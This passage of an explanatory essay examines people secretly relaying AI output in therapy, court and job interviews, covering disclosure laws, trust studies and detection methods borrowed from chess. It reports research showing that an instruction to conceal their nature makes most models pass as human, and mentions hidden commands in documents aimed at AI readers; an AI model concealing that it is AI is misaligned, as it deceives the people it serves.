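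| A program is recording the client or sending their words to another company | Object, or keep confidential plans out of the call | The client's, and that of anyone the client talks about |
| The name and version of the program | Look up how often it is wrong and what its maker does with recordings | That of clients with time to check, and of later investigators |

AI can record the listener without writing the speaker's answers, and vice versa, though the two are easy to confuse. NPR's *Therapists are using AI to take notes* describes Molly Quinn, a librarian in Arkansas, who asked for time to research an AI note-taking tool before her therapist used it. Halfway through that session, she noticed that the therapist was not writing notes and that a propped-up iPad was recording her. Such tools only draft notes, so the therapist presumably still chose every word Quinn heard, but Quinn left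 her because of the recording.

In *Huffman*, by contrast, Applewhite said his system worked offline, so no outside company received the judge's questions, but a model wrote his answers.

### A therapist's shared screen

Al-Sibai's *Patients Furious at Therapists Secretly Using AI* retells a case that MIT Technology Review published in September 2025. Declan, a 31-year-old in Los Angeles, was in an online therapy session and suggested that he and his therapist turn off their cameras because the connection was poor. The therapist accidentally shared his own screen, and Declan watched him enter Declan's words into ChatGPT and summarise or pick from its replies.

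Declan didn't mention that the therapist was using ChatGPT, and began repeating its suggestions back to him. When ChatGPT proposed asking whether Declan's thinking was too black and white, Declan said it might be, and the therapist replied, "Exactly." For part of the session, both men were repeating ChatGPT's output, but only Declan knew it. When Declan confronted him at their next meeting, the therapist cried and explained that he had run out of ideas, but he still charged for the session.

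Declan needed to know that a model was suggesting his therapist's replies and where his own words were going. The therapist may have used some independent judgement in choosing among the suggestions, and the question about black-and-white thinking may have been a good one. But Declan was paying for his attention, and the therapist apparently thought Declan had made a breakthrough when he was repeating suggestions from the therapist's screen. Declan had also told him private things without knowing that they were going to a software company.

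### The gap in AI disclosure laws

Many AI disclosure laws require notice only when a person interacts with an AI system, so they would not have helped Declan, who was interacting with a man using AI.

The main European rule is Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide AI systems must make sure people know when they are interacting directly with one, unless this is obvious. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that "directly" means the AI itself communicates with the person "rather than through a human intermediary".

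The European Commission's July guidelines (2026) give two examples of what falls outside the rule: customer service workers who use AI tools to help them communicate, and AI output that reaches someone through another person. Together, these examples describe agent-assist calls and the footbridge call very well.

Under the guidelines, a company doesn't qualify for this exception merely because a human could step in or review the output. A service that mixes AI-written replies with human ones must disclose the AI-written ones unless humans have "properly reviewed and sent" them and are the main people the customer deals with.

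It is debatable whether this limit covers the insurance worker who told a customer that burst pipes were covered "all year round". The customer was certainly dealing with the worker, but reading a line on a screen for three seconds is not a proper review. However, the limit seems aimed at services where a bot would otherwise answer the customer, and the example of customer service workers does not require them to check anything. The second reading fits the text better, so Article 50(1) probably does not cover most spoken relaying. A court could still disagree, because the guidelines are not binding.

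Even if the article did apply, the duty would fall on the software's provider, which is not on the call. Article 50 gives deployers such as the insurer some other duties. The insurer has to tell a customer if the software analyses her voice for emotions such as anger but, oddly, does not have to tell her that the software wrote the answers she is hearing.

American state laws have similar gaps. Under Utah's 2024 law, as amended in 2025, a business that uses generative AI to interact with a consumer must say so if the consumer clearly asks. Members of licensed professions must disclose it without being asked in high-risk interactions, such as giving personalised medical or legal advice. But the law defines generative AI as a system that simulates conversation with a consumer and works with little or no human oversight. A company whose workers read out a model's answers could argue that its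 customers converse with humans, and that those humans oversee the model. The second argument is weak if the workers have no time to check the answers, but the first may be enough to exempt the company.

California's law on bots, in force since 2019, makes it illegal to use a bot online to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions are all, or nearly all, "not the result of a person". That definition doesn't seem to cover an engineer who relays AI output on a video call, because the engineer is plainly a person.

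### Is the gap justified?

The best argument for the gap is that people ignore notices they see all the time. The European Commission's guidelines warn of this "banner blindness" even for chatbots. If a worker had to announce every AI-assisted search for a policy number, customers would soon stop listening and would miss the announcement that mattered. The customer can also question the human on the call and complain about them.

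But according to the guidelines, Article 50(1) exists so that people can decide how far to trust what they hear and avoid relying on it too much. The customer with the burst pipe needed that help as much as someone typing to a chatbot, because the same sentence was just as likely to be wrong when a person relayed it. As the rule stands, a company can probably avoid the duty to disclose by paying someone to read the screen aloud.

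Consumer law closes part of the gap. The European Commission points out that the EU's ban on misleading actions and omissions applies whatever Article 50 of the AI Act requires. An insurer that advertises advice from experts but has new staff read out AI answers they don't understand could break that ban.

A better model is another California law, in force since January 2025. It requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write messages to patients about their health to disclose this in the messages and explain how to reach a human. The law covers both spoken and written messages, but exempts those that a licensed health professional has read and reviewed. Whether disclosure is required therefore depends on who composed the words and whether a competent person checked them, regardless of whose voice the patient hears.

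A similar rule for sales calls would require notice unless someone who knows the policy assessed the answer before the customer heard it. The employer, who chose the software, should give the notice, perhaps in a recorded message at the start of the call. A volunteer such as the engineer should tell the client personally.

### Illinois's law on AI in therapy

Illinois has gone further by restricting what therapists may use AI for. IDFPR, the state's professional regulator, announced the law in August 2025 in the press release *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* lets licensed therapists use AI for administrative work such as billing. They may also use it for "supplementary support", such as keeping notes, as long as it involves no therapeutic communication, which includes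 offering guidance, reassurance or empathy. AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions, talk to clients therapeutically or detect their emotions. The maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation.

A therapist in Chicago who did what Declan's therapist did would probably break this law, because using AI to suggest questions during a session is neither administrative work nor supplementary support. The client's consent would make no difference. But one clause forbids AI-generated therapeutic recommendations only if the therapist has not reviewed and approved them, so the therapist could claim to have reviewed each suggestion before saying it. The therapist would struggle to show that a few seconds were enough for that review.

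A therapist may use AI to help with notes from a recorded or transcribed session only if the client first receives written notice of the AI use and its specific purpose, and then agrees in writing. The client can withdraw that consent later. Accepting general terms of use that mention AI among other things does not count as consent, nor does closing a pop-up window or agreeing because of deception.

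Under these rules, Quinn's request for time to think would have counted as a refusal. But a client may agree to a form without understanding it. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told NPR that people scroll past consent forms or feel pressured to agree, and that therapists should always discuss recording aloud. A client who depends on a therapist may find it hard to refuse even after such a discussion.

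### Consent and declarations in court

Madison County, Illinois, is in the same federal district as Judge Rosenstengel's courtroom, but one of its state judges has been less strict about AI. Libbra and Shoaff, in *Fake Law, Real Trouble*, describe an order that Judge Sarah D. Smith issued for civil cases in September 2025, and which now applies in other courtrooms in the county too. Lawyers may use AI during depositions and court proceedings only on three conditions:

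- all parties consent to the specific tool;
- the tool meets privacy restrictions;
- the tool does not store any information.

The first condition makes secret use a breach of the order and lets the other side look up the tool before agreeing to it. But it also gives the other side a veto. A landlord's lawyer has no reason to let a tenant without a lawyer consult a model, so it would be hardest on people with the least help. It would be fairer to leave the decision to the judge.

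The ban on storage protects confidential information, but it also prevents anyone from keeping the kind of record that revealed the suggested answers in *R v FGD*. Smith may have been thinking mainly of transcription tools, since the order as Libbra and Shoaff describe it does not specifically mention reading out answers. For a tool that suggests answers, a court could have the log kept under seal and opened only if a dispute arises.

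Proposals in England concentrate on witnesses. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, has consulted on requiring a declaration that AI did not generate the content of a witness statement for trial. According to Reed Smith, "generate" would include strengthening, diluting or rephrasing the evidence, but tools that only transcribe or check grammar would be exempt. The Council also asked whether experts should have to name the AI tools they used. In June 2026 it reported a strong consensus that existing professional duties are enough for lawyers' own written arguments. The difference makes sense because lawyers, unlike witnesses, may rely on other people's work.

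*Godwin v Godwin*, a High Court case from April 2026, shows why the name of the tool matters. The defendant and his former wife had prepared their witness statements with a "digital assistant", a term as uninformative as the "system" Applewhite mentioned to Rosenstengel. The assistant turned out to be ChatGPT. They said they had used it only for grammar, spelling and presentation, but could not produce their original drafts. The court could not be sure the words were their own and treated the evidence with caution.

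The proposed declaration covers written statements, so it would not stop a witness from wearing smart glasses in the witness box. Courts could deal with that by having remote witnesses swear that no person or program is helping them answer.

Lawyers may need to disclose their use of AI to their clients as well as to the court. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 advises lawyers to get a client's informed consent before putting confidential information into an AI tool that learns from what it receives. It says a standard clause in the lawyer's contract is not enough. A client has an even stronger reason to want to know if the lawyer plans to answer the judge by reading AI output from a screen, because those answers can lose the case.

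### Software vendors as eavesdroppers

Some American callers have challenged live AI assistance under laws that predate it by decades. California's privacy act of 1967 generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it or listens in, and lets victims claim $5,000 per violation. The law does not treat a participant in a conversation as an eavesdropper, so the lawsuits often depend on whether a software vendor is a separate listener or merely a tool of the company the caller phoned.

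Federal judges in California have disagreed about how to decide this. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a case about software that recorded website visits, the judge treated the vendor as an extension of its customer, like the maker of a tape recorder. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), another judge asked whether the vendor was capable of using the information for its own purposes.

The second test was important in *Ambriz v. Google*. The plaintiffs had called the customer service lines of companies including Verizon and Hulu. They alleged that, without their consent, Google's agent-assist software had transcribed their calls and suggested replies to the workers. Google argued that it was only supplying a tool. In February 2025, Judge Rita Lin let the case continue because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Google could use the calls to improve its own AI models. Under this test, it did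 not matter whether Google had done so. At that stage, she had to assume the allegations were true, so her ruling does not show that Google broke the law.

The capability test gives vendors a reason to design software that cannot reuse what callers say. It is harsh on a vendor that could reuse the calls but never does, though callers have no way to find out whether a vendor reuses them.

These laws protect what the customer says and mostly don't address who wrote the reply. A company could comply by announcing, "Another company's AI service is listening to this call," and customers would still not know that the service was composing the answers. A relayer who types the questions by hand doesn't record anyone, but an engineer in California who lets a phone app listen to a client may be taking a legal risk, even if the engineer never reads any of the app's advice aloud.

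### What disclosure does to trust

A relayer who discloses that they are using AI may lose the listener's trust. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on how people judge professors, managers, analysts, investment funds and others who disclose that they used AI. In every experiment, participants had less trust in those who disclosed AI use than in those who did not. The wording of the disclosure did not remove the effect, and it made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The effect was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use.

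This gives a relayer a reason to keep quiet. Suppose, with invented figures, that disclosing the model lowers the client's trust in the engineer by 10 points, while exposure by someone else lowers it by 20. If the chance of exposure is one in ten, secrecy lowers trust by only 2 points on average, so the engineer does better by hiding the model. Disclosure becomes the better choice only when the chance of exposure is above one in two. A penalty for secret use makes disclosure more attractive by increasing the engineer's loss from exposure.

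Companies are also tempted not to disclose their use of AI, since disclosure reduced sales in the loan-renewal experiment. In early 2023 Koko, an online mental health service, reported that its users had rated messages people wrote with a language model's help higher than messages people wrote alone. Its co-founder, Rob Morris, said the approach stopped working once users learned that a model had helped write the messages.

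Some of this loss of trust is deserved. A client who learns that a model wrote the engineer's answer should treat it as weaker evidence of the engineer's competence, and disclosure is meant to let the client do that. But an engineer who checked every line may lose trust along with one who checked nothing.

Some evidence suggests that the penalty depends on what other people do. In *AI-Mediated Communication*, Jakesch and colleagues (2019) asked people to rate how much they trusted Airbnb hosts based on their written profiles. People who thought AI had written all the profiles trusted the hosts about as much as people who thought humans had. But people who thought they were seeing a mixture distrusted the hosts whose profiles they believed AI had written. If this carries over to conversation, a relayer who discloses loses less trust when everyone else has to disclose too. But Schilke and Reimann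 found a penalty even when disclosure was compulsory, so a rule would probably reduce the loss of trust without eliminating it.

A listener's reaction to disclosure also depends on whether they use AI themselves. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025), people judged workers who used AI to be lazier and less competent. But in a simulated hiring task, managers who used AI tended to prefer candidates who also did. The penalty may therefore shrink as more people use AI at work, though an examiner or a therapy client will still have good reasons to object.

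### Could the model give the warning?

If relayers have reasons to keep quiet, the model might give the warning instead. Judge Rosenstengel tried this in a footnote to her order in *Huffman*, described in Reason's *Judge's Opinion Gives Instructions to "Any AI Agent Reading This Order"* (2026). Radar Digital's *US judge bans AI in hearings and warns chatbots* (2026) reports that she asked AI agents to warn users. The warning is meant for people who ask a model for analysis during a hearing.

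This could help a tenant who doesn't know the rule. But a model will see the footnote only if somebody gives it the order, it finds the order in a search, or the order was in its training data. Developers also train models not to obey instructions in documents, because attackers hide commands in web pages and emails. A model that reads the footnote may tell the user about the judge's request or ignore it. The warning would go to the lawyer, who could keep reading out answers, as Applewhite did after the judge's own warning.

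*Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of telling people that they are dealing with AI. A company can put a label on its website or play a message at the start of a call, but it can also leave these out. Developers can build hidden marks into a model's output, but people need the right software to find them. Gausen and colleagues favour the third, which is to train models to say that they are AI whenever a user directly asks. A model could still play a character, such as a maths tutor, but could not claim to be human. In their tests, models often said they were AI under ordinary conditions, but did so much less when playing a human character and hardly ever when told to hide it.

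*REALITYTEST* (2026) asked 784 people in 49 countries what they would say to find out whether they were talking to a human or an AI. They asked directly in only 31 per cent of their responses. In others, they asked whether the other party was married or suggested a video call, and 37 per cent of responses did not probe for an answer at all. This is a problem for laws like Utah's, which often require disclosure only if the customer clearly asks.

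The researchers then gave models roles such as customer service agent at a bank and asked them the direct questions. The 17 text models disclosed that they were AI between 8 and 92 per cent of the time, and the six speech models between 10 and 57 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate, while OpenAI's GPT-4o had a rate of 13 per cent and its later GPT-5.1 had 86. The wording of the question made more difference than the choice of model. A single instruction to conceal that they were AI brought even the best models below 30 per cent. Newer models may do better, but these results suggest that a company can often make its chatbot pass as human.

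Even if a model's output were always truthful, that would not solve the problem in live relaying, because the output goes to the relayer, who can skip a line such as "I am an AI system". The AI Act requires providers to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text, and the grace period for older systems ended on 2 December 2026. But a mark in a file's hidden data is lost when someone reads the text aloud.

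The direct question also fails on the footbridge call. If the client asks, "Am I talking to an AI?", the engineer can truthfully say no. The client would have to ask whether a program is suggesting the answers. The phone on the desk would pick up that question too, and an honest model might write "Yes" on the screen, where only the engineer can see it.

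## How live AI help can be detected

If the engineer on the footbridge call doesn't mention the model, the client has to notice it without help. Experiments suggest that most people in the client's position notice something odd but attribute it to shyness, nerves or acting.

### Whether listeners notice

The closest evidence comes from the echoborg experiments, in which a person spoke a chatbot's replies. In one of three studies in *A truly human interface*, 41 people each spent ten minutes talking to someone they took for another volunteer. A chatbot chose every reply. Twenty-one people read the replies on a screen, and for the other 20, a young woman heard them through a hidden earpiece and repeated them face to face. Afterwards, 14 of the 21 who read the replies said they had felt they were talking to a machine, compared with 3 of the 20 who met the woman.

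The conversations still went badly. Fifteen of the 20 suspected that the woman was acting or using a script, and on average they rated their comfort at 3.4 out of 10, compared with 5.5 for those who read the replies. Her answers were slow and often made little sense, and many people thought this was part of her personality. *Offscreen and in the chair next to you* (Corti and Gillespie, 2015) reports that people most often described her as "awkward", followed by "shy" and "introverted", and that three called her "autistic".

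In the other two studies, the researchers told people to look for a machine. In the first, 41 people questioned a human and a chatbot at the same time and had to say which was the human. All 21 who read the replies got it right, as did 18 of the 20 who heard two women repeat them. In the second, 58 people each talked to one partner and had to judge whether the words came from a chatbot or from a person pretending to be one. The words always came from a chatbot, but 22 of the 28 people who heard them from a woman thought she was pretending, while only 11 of the 30 who read them as text thought a person was pretending.

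A warning therefore helped when people could compare the chatbot with a human, but much less when they could choose an innocent explanation instead. The client on the footbridge call has no second engineer for comparison and can think of many innocent explanations.

These chatbots were primitive, and relaying is harder to notice when the words make sense. Corti and Gillespie also had a 12-year-old boy and a university professor speak for each other in mock interviews, and the vast majority of interviewers believed the answers were the speaker's own. A current model's answers are closer to the hidden professor's than to a 2015 chatbot's. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) reports that people judged GPT-4 to be human in 54 per cent of text conversations, compared with 22 per cent for ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. They judged real humans to be human only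 67 per cent of the time.

On a video call, people may still be able to recognize an AI avatar. Participants in *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026) mentioned its face, its voice and the lag before it answered. Of these signs, only the lag applies to a human relayer, whose face and voice are real.

Nobody appears to have repeated the echoborg experiments with a language model. The nearest equivalent is an experiment from early 2024 by interviewing.io, a company that sells interview practice. As Mroczka describes in *How hard is it to cheat in technical interviews with ChatGPT?*, the company told experienced programmers to use ChatGPT in mock interviews and did not tell the interviewers. No interviewer reported suspecting it in the 32 usable interviews, though the questionnaire gave them several chances to. When candidates did not understand ChatGPT's answer and floundered, the interviewers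 blamed a lack of practice. But the calls had no video, and the interviewers had no particular reason to be suspicious.

Many interviewers doubt that they can spot AI cheating. In *Four Years of GenAI* (2026), only 27 per cent of hiring professionals were very or extremely confident that they could tell AI-assisted work from a candidate's own skills in an interview.

### The signs that gave people away

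In the documented cases, someone usually noticed a pause, a voice that sounded like someone reading aloud, a stray sound or a light. Each of these can have an innocent cause.

| Sign | Where it appeared | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Long pauses before answers | *Oneta*, *Huffman* | Nerves, a second language, an interpreter, a speech impairment, a slow connection |
| Reading aloud from a screen | *Jones*, *Huffman* | Notes, or captions for a deaf person |
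| Interference or a voice from a device | *Oneta* | A hearing aid, a faulty microphone, an ordinary phone call |
| A light in a lens | An exam in Guangzhou | A reflection, or smart glasses that are on but not showing answers |

According to Dunya News' *AI smart glasses cheating attempt foiled during university exam in China* (2026), invigilators saw a green light flashing in a student's glasses about ten minutes into a university exam in July 2026. They told the student to take the glasses off, and the student then admitted using them.

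In all four cases, the sign led somebody to ask a question or inspect a device, and the resulting admission or call log was much better evidence than the sign itself. Jakstys, the witness in *Oneta*, was speaking through an interpreter, so his pauses alone would have proved very little.

Some interviewers find relaying easy to spot. Fortune (2024) reports that Greg Yang, a co-founder of the AI company xAI, caught a candidate using the model Claude and called it "way too obvious". But interviewers can only describe the candidates they caught, so their accounts don't show how many they missed.

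The advice to interviewers can also cast suspicion on honest people. *State of AI Interview Cheating in 2026* (Vijayvergiya, 2026), a report from the interview company Fabric, recommends looking for a three-to-five-second delay after every question, however easy. This is better evidence than one long pause, because people normally answer easy questions faster, but an interpreter or a bad connection also delays every answer. The report also treats a perfect solution given without hesitation as suspicious, so honest candidates can look suspicious whether or not they pause.

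The second suspicion has some basis. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) uses fillers, repetitions and corrections as evidence that speech is spontaneous, since people reading a script need them less. However, a candidate who has practised an answer many times may also deliver it smoothly. The paper mainly studies how people's speech has picked up language models' habits, so a candidate who sounds like ChatGPT may just have used it a lot.

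Eye movements are ambiguous too. The Duolingo English Test, which people take at home, has experimented with software that estimates where a test taker is looking in each frame of the video. *AI-assisted Gaze Detection for Proctoring Online Exams* (2024) describes it as an aid for human proctors, who can select a cluster of glances and watch those moments again. This is a sensible use, because a person watching the video may see an innocent reason for the glances, such as a pet in the room.

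Other software tries to judge honesty from the face. In *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* (2026), a program estimated how much applicants were promoting themselves or faking more accurately than human interviewers did. But the researchers checked these estimates against the applicants' own reports, and they did not study people relaying AI output.

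The echoborg results suggest that autistic people are most at risk of a false accusation. Three people took a relayer for an autistic woman. An interviewer who has learned to look for relaying could easily make the opposite mistake with an autistic candidate who pauses, avoids eye contact and answers formally.

### Do 38.5 per cent of candidates cheat?

The most widely repeated figure on relaying in job interviews comes from Fabric's report, in which Vijayvergiya analysed 19,368 interviews from July 2025 to January 2026 and found signs of cheating in 38.5 per cent of candidates. The rate was 48 per cent for technical jobs and 12 per cent for sales jobs.

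Fabric's own AI interviewer conducted these interviews. Its software combined more than 20 signals, such as response times and language patterns, into an estimated probability that the candidate was cheating, and the report counted everyone above 40 per cent as cheating. The count therefore includes candidates who were probably honest by the software's own estimate, such as anyone with a score of 41 per cent. The report lists gaze tracking among the signals, but according to a later passage on the same page, Fabric does not rely on gaze detection.

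The report says that Fabric's software detects 85 per cent of cheating. Fabric sells the software, and the report ends by inviting employers to book a demonstration. That commercial interest doesn't make the figure wrong, but interpreting it requires a false positive rate (the share of honest people whom the software wrongly flags), which the report doesn't give.

The estimate of how many candidates cheated depends heavily on the missing number, the share of honest candidates the software wrongly flags. If the software catches 85 per cent of cheats and never flags an honest candidate, about 45 per cent of the candidates cheated. With the same catch rate, that figure falls to about 28 per cent if the software wrongly flags 20 per cent of honest candidates, and to about 15 per cent if it wrongly flags 30 per cent. If it wrongly flags 38.5 per cent, it would produce Fabric's result even if nobody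 had cheated.

A company can measure how often its software wrongly flags people by running it on people who could not have cheated. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) did this for written work. It ran a commercial detector on application essays from the three years before ChatGPT, and the detector flagged almost none. Fabric could test volunteers in a room without devices. It would need to include nervous people and people speaking a second language, because the average error rate can be low even when the rate for one group is high. *Can ChatGPT pass a physics degree?* (2024) notes that earlier studies found significant false positive rates in text detectors, especially for non-native English speakers.

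The figure became more definite as people repeated it. A month later, Vijayvergiya (2026), in *How Employers Are Trying to Fight Cheating During Interviews*, described the same results as "Actually detected cheating". *When Candidates Can Fake Skills in Real Time*, from the American human resources association SHRM, repeated the 38.5 per cent without mentioning the 40 per cent threshold. SocialTalent's *Fabric’s Cheating Data Argues Against the Interview It Sells* is more careful and advises readers to treat the numbers as a vendor's account rather than an independent audit.

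Independent data are scarce. *How AI is changing tech interviews* (Orosz, 2025) includes an interviewing.io survey of 63 interviewers. Among those at large technology companies, 81 per cent had suspected a candidate of using AI to cheat, and 31 per cent said they had definitely caught one. The share of candidates who cheat could be much lower, because each interviewer meets many candidates. For example, if each interviewer had met 50 candidates and 1 per cent of candidates relayed AI output, about 40 per cent of interviewers would have met at least one who did.

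*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) cites an estimate that 33 to 46 per cent of workers on an online task site used a language model when paid to summarise a text. But a summary written with nobody watching is much easier to hand over to a model than a live conversation. No independent study appears to have measured how many candidates relay AI output in interviews, so an employer who assumes that four in ten do is relying on Fabric's software.

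### How chess officials look for engine moves

Chess has dealt with a similar problem for two decades. Chess programs, called engines, play far better than any human, so a player who secretly receives their moves can beat almost anyone. At the 2006 world championship, Veselin Topalov's side accused his opponent, Vladimir Kramnik, of consulting an engine during trips to the bathroom. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Ken Regan ’81*, nobody had a statistical method for testing such a claim, so Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, volunteered to develop one.

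Counting how often a player chose the engine's top move is not enough to show that the player had help, because good players often find that move themselves, and in some positions almost any player would. ChessBase describes an early case in which a player's moves matched the engine's suspiciously often. When Regan excluded the moves that were practically forced, the player's match rate was normal.

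Regan's method estimates how often an honest player of the same strength would have matched the engine in the same positions. It works in four steps:

1. An engine assigns a value to every legal move in each position.
2. A statistical model uses these values and the player's rating, a number based on past results, to estimate how likely the player is to choose each move.
3. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of matches with the engine, and the normal variation around it.
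4. The difference between the actual and expected numbers, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of the normal variation), gives a z-score.

*Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* (Regan, 2025) gives figures for a quick version of the test. A strong amateur with a rating of 2100 should match the engine on about 50 moves out of 100, with a standard deviation of 5. If the player matches it on 65, the z-score is (65 − 50) / 5 = 3, which an honest player would reach about once in 750 tries. Expected match rates fall in a narrow range, from about 39 per cent for a modest club player rated 1400 to about 61 per cent for a world-class player rated 2800.

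The quick version uses broad averages, so officials use it only for screening. The full test examines the positions the player faced, and often clears someone whose screening score looked high. The student newspaper The Spectrum reports Regan's analysis of a game by the American grandmaster Hans Niemann, whom Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, suspected of cheating in 2022. Niemann matched the engine on 71 per cent of his moves, about 10 percentage points more than a player of Carlsen's class usually would. But the positions were easy to play, and the model predicted 69 per cent.

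The international chess federation, FIDE, lets officials presume cheating from statistics alone, but only at extreme scores. Its *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) set the threshold at 5.00 for in-person games, which an honest player would reach about once in 3.5 million tries, and at 4.25 for online games, which an honest player would reach about once in 100,000. Above these scores, players in disciplinary proceedings must prove their innocence. If there is other evidence, such as a video, a score of 2.50 is enough to support it.

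The method has helped to catch people. Time reports that the grandmaster Igors Rausis confessed in 2019 when officials confronted him with Regan's data.

### Why the method does not work for speech

Speech lacks several things that Regan relies on, which makes it harder for a company to compare a candidate's answers with a model's in the same way.

A chess position has a limited number of legal moves, and an engine can put a value on each, but the client's question about steel has many good answers, and the model may word its answer differently each time. A match in content proves little if any competent engineer would say the same thing, such as "Steel is lighter, so the foundations can be smaller." A forced move in chess is weak evidence of engine use for the same reason.

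Regan also knows how strong a player normally is, because a rating summarises many earlier games. An interviewer usually has a CV but no record of how well the candidate answers questions, and a witness may never have testified before.

A few chess games provide a hundred moves or more to measure, but an interview may provide only a dozen answers, some to very easy questions. Some help leaves almost no wording to compare. *LLAMAPIE* (2025) describes an earpiece assistant that whispers only one to three words at a time.

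Even if someone solved these problems, they would have to test the method on thousands of honest speakers before anyone could rely on a z-score of 5. Interviewers and examiners can, however, borrow the caution used in chess, which comes from simple arithmetic.

### What a positive result is worth

Suppose a test catches 90 per cent of relayers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest people. Whether a flagged person is almost certainly guilty depends on the base rate, the share of people tested who are relaying. The table shows what happens when 10,000 people take the test.

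| | If 10% relay | If 1% relay |
|---|---|---|
| Relayers | 1,000 | 100 |
| Relayers the test flags | 900 | 90 |
| Honest people the test flags | 450 | 495 |
| Share of flagged people who relayed | 67% | 15% |

The test is equally good in both columns, but the second has so many honest people that the 5 per cent wrongly flagged far outnumber the relayers. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of relayers the test catches and *f* the false positive rate, the share of flagged people who relayed is *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

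When few people relay, reducing wrongful flags improves a test's reliability much more than catching more relayers does. If 1 per cent of people relay, and a test catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags about 5 per cent of honest people, only about 15 per cent of those flagged will have relayed. Catching 99 per cent of relayers raises that share only to 17 per cent, while cutting wrongful flags to one honest person in a thousand raises it to about 90 per cent. A company that advertises only its detection rate therefore leaves out the more important number, the rate of wrongful flags.

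The base rate also explains why FIDE sets different thresholds for in-person and online chess. Regan (2024), in *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation*, puts the cheating rate at between one in 5,000 and one in 10,000 in person, and between one in 50 and one in 200 online. He considers a z-score of 3.54, which an honest player reaches about once in 5,000 tries. Among 10,000 players in either setting, about two honest ones would score that high by luck. There might be only one cheat among the 10,000 in person, but there would be between 50 and 200 online.

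Testing many people creates a similar problem. Regan points out that FIDE events produce nearly 100,000 results a year, so a few honest players will get scores that look almost impossible. In his 2023 screening, a weak player who won only 4 points out of 9 got a score equivalent to a z-score of 5. An employer who screens thousands of candidates should expect a few strange results from honest candidates.

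### Penalties and appeals

A flag from the test in the table is a good reason to ask another question or repeat the interview in person. Heavier penalties should require stronger evidence, and a flag is too weak to justify banning someone from a profession, because even when 10 per cent of people relay AI output, a third of those the test flags are honest.

A second test can help if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If 1 per cent of people relay and everyone flagged takes a second test that meets this condition and is equally accurate, about 77 per cent of those who fail both will have relayed. However, a candidate with a stammer may fail both a test of pauses and a test of speech rhythm for the same reason. Running the same software on the same recording again adds nothing, so it does not give the candidate a real appeal.

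A fair appeal would let the accused person see the evidence and explain it to someone who did not make the original decision. It should also offer a supervised retest where possible. This is possible for a candidate, who can answer new questions in a room without devices, but not for a witness, who has already given their evidence once.

The burden of proof should normally stay with the accuser, because honest candidates can't easily prove there was nothing on their screen. FIDE can justify reversing the burden because its threshold is so extreme and Regan has tested his model on millions of simulated results. Sellers of interview software shouldn't get a similar presumption without similar evidence.

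FIDE also protects players from careless accusations. It keeps investigations confidential and treats a complaint as manifestly unfounded if its only basis is that someone played better than expected for their rating. An interviewer who suspects a candidate only because the answers are better than the CV makes the same mistake.

The best-known case under these rules is that of Kramnik, who had himself been accused of cheating twenty years earlier. In July 2026 FIDE announced that its ethics commission had banned him for two years, with the second year suspended, over a series of public statements linking other players, including David Navara and Daniel Naroditsky, to cheating. The commission punished him for accusing identifiable people in public without enough verification. It did not decide whether his method of detecting cheating was sound, partly because he had not fully disclosed it.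 He said he would appeal.

Naroditsky, an American grandmaster popular for his chess videos, denied cheating. He died in October 2025, at 29, of an abnormal heartbeat that a toxicology report attributed to an accidental overdose. In his last livestream, he said of the accusations, "if I start doing well, people assume the worst of intentions" (Brown, 2026, *Chess federation suspends former world champion*). An acquittal may do little to remove such suspicion.

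Job candidates usually have less protection than chess players. An employer can reject a candidate because of a software score without telling them, so an honest candidate may never know they have something to appeal. Orosz quotes an interviewer at Meta who says that interviewers there must now record whether they suspect cheating, and why. A written reason at least lets someone else at the company check the judgment, and the candidate should see it too.

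### Making relaying harder

Prevention avoids many of these problems because nobody has to decide who is lying by interpreting things like pauses. One way to do this is to have every candidate leave their phone and glasses outside the room.

FIDE relies heavily on such rules. Bringing a phone, smart glasses or even a pen into the playing hall can be an offence in itself, and refusing a search is also an offence. If Regan's estimates are right, cheating is 25 to 200 times more common online than in person. Searches probably don't explain all of the difference, since online players also face less social pressure and can often play for free.

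Strict rules have drawbacks. ChessBase's *Malcolm Pein on Unfair Play* describes an open revolt at a team event in Prague for older players, where officials would not let them stay in the hall after their games. Device bans also need exceptions for people who use hearing aids or captions.

Successful prevention also makes detection less reliable. If only one person in 5,000 relays in a supervised room, the test from the table would flag about 500 honest people out of 10,000 and catch at most two relayers. Adding a second safeguard is therefore not always an improvement, and an exam board that searches everyone at the door should require much stronger evidence from its software than an employer who interviews online.

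Original questions can help without any surveillance. In Mroczka's experiment, candidates using ChatGPT passed 73 per cent of interviews with standard puzzles but only 25 per cent of those with original questions, compared with the company's usual pass rate of 53 per cent. Current models are much better at original questions, so the exact figures are out of date.

Follow-up questions remain useful for longer, particularly when they require information the model doesn't have. Interviewers in Orosz's survey ask candidates why they made a choice, or what would happen if they removed a particular line of code. A live model can answer the second question and may invent an answer to the first. It has more trouble with details the interviewer can check, such as what a former colleague objected to in the candidate's last project. Some interviewers also repeat a question later, expecting a model's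 answer to change. This is a weaker test because an honest candidate may also change their answer after thinking of a better one.

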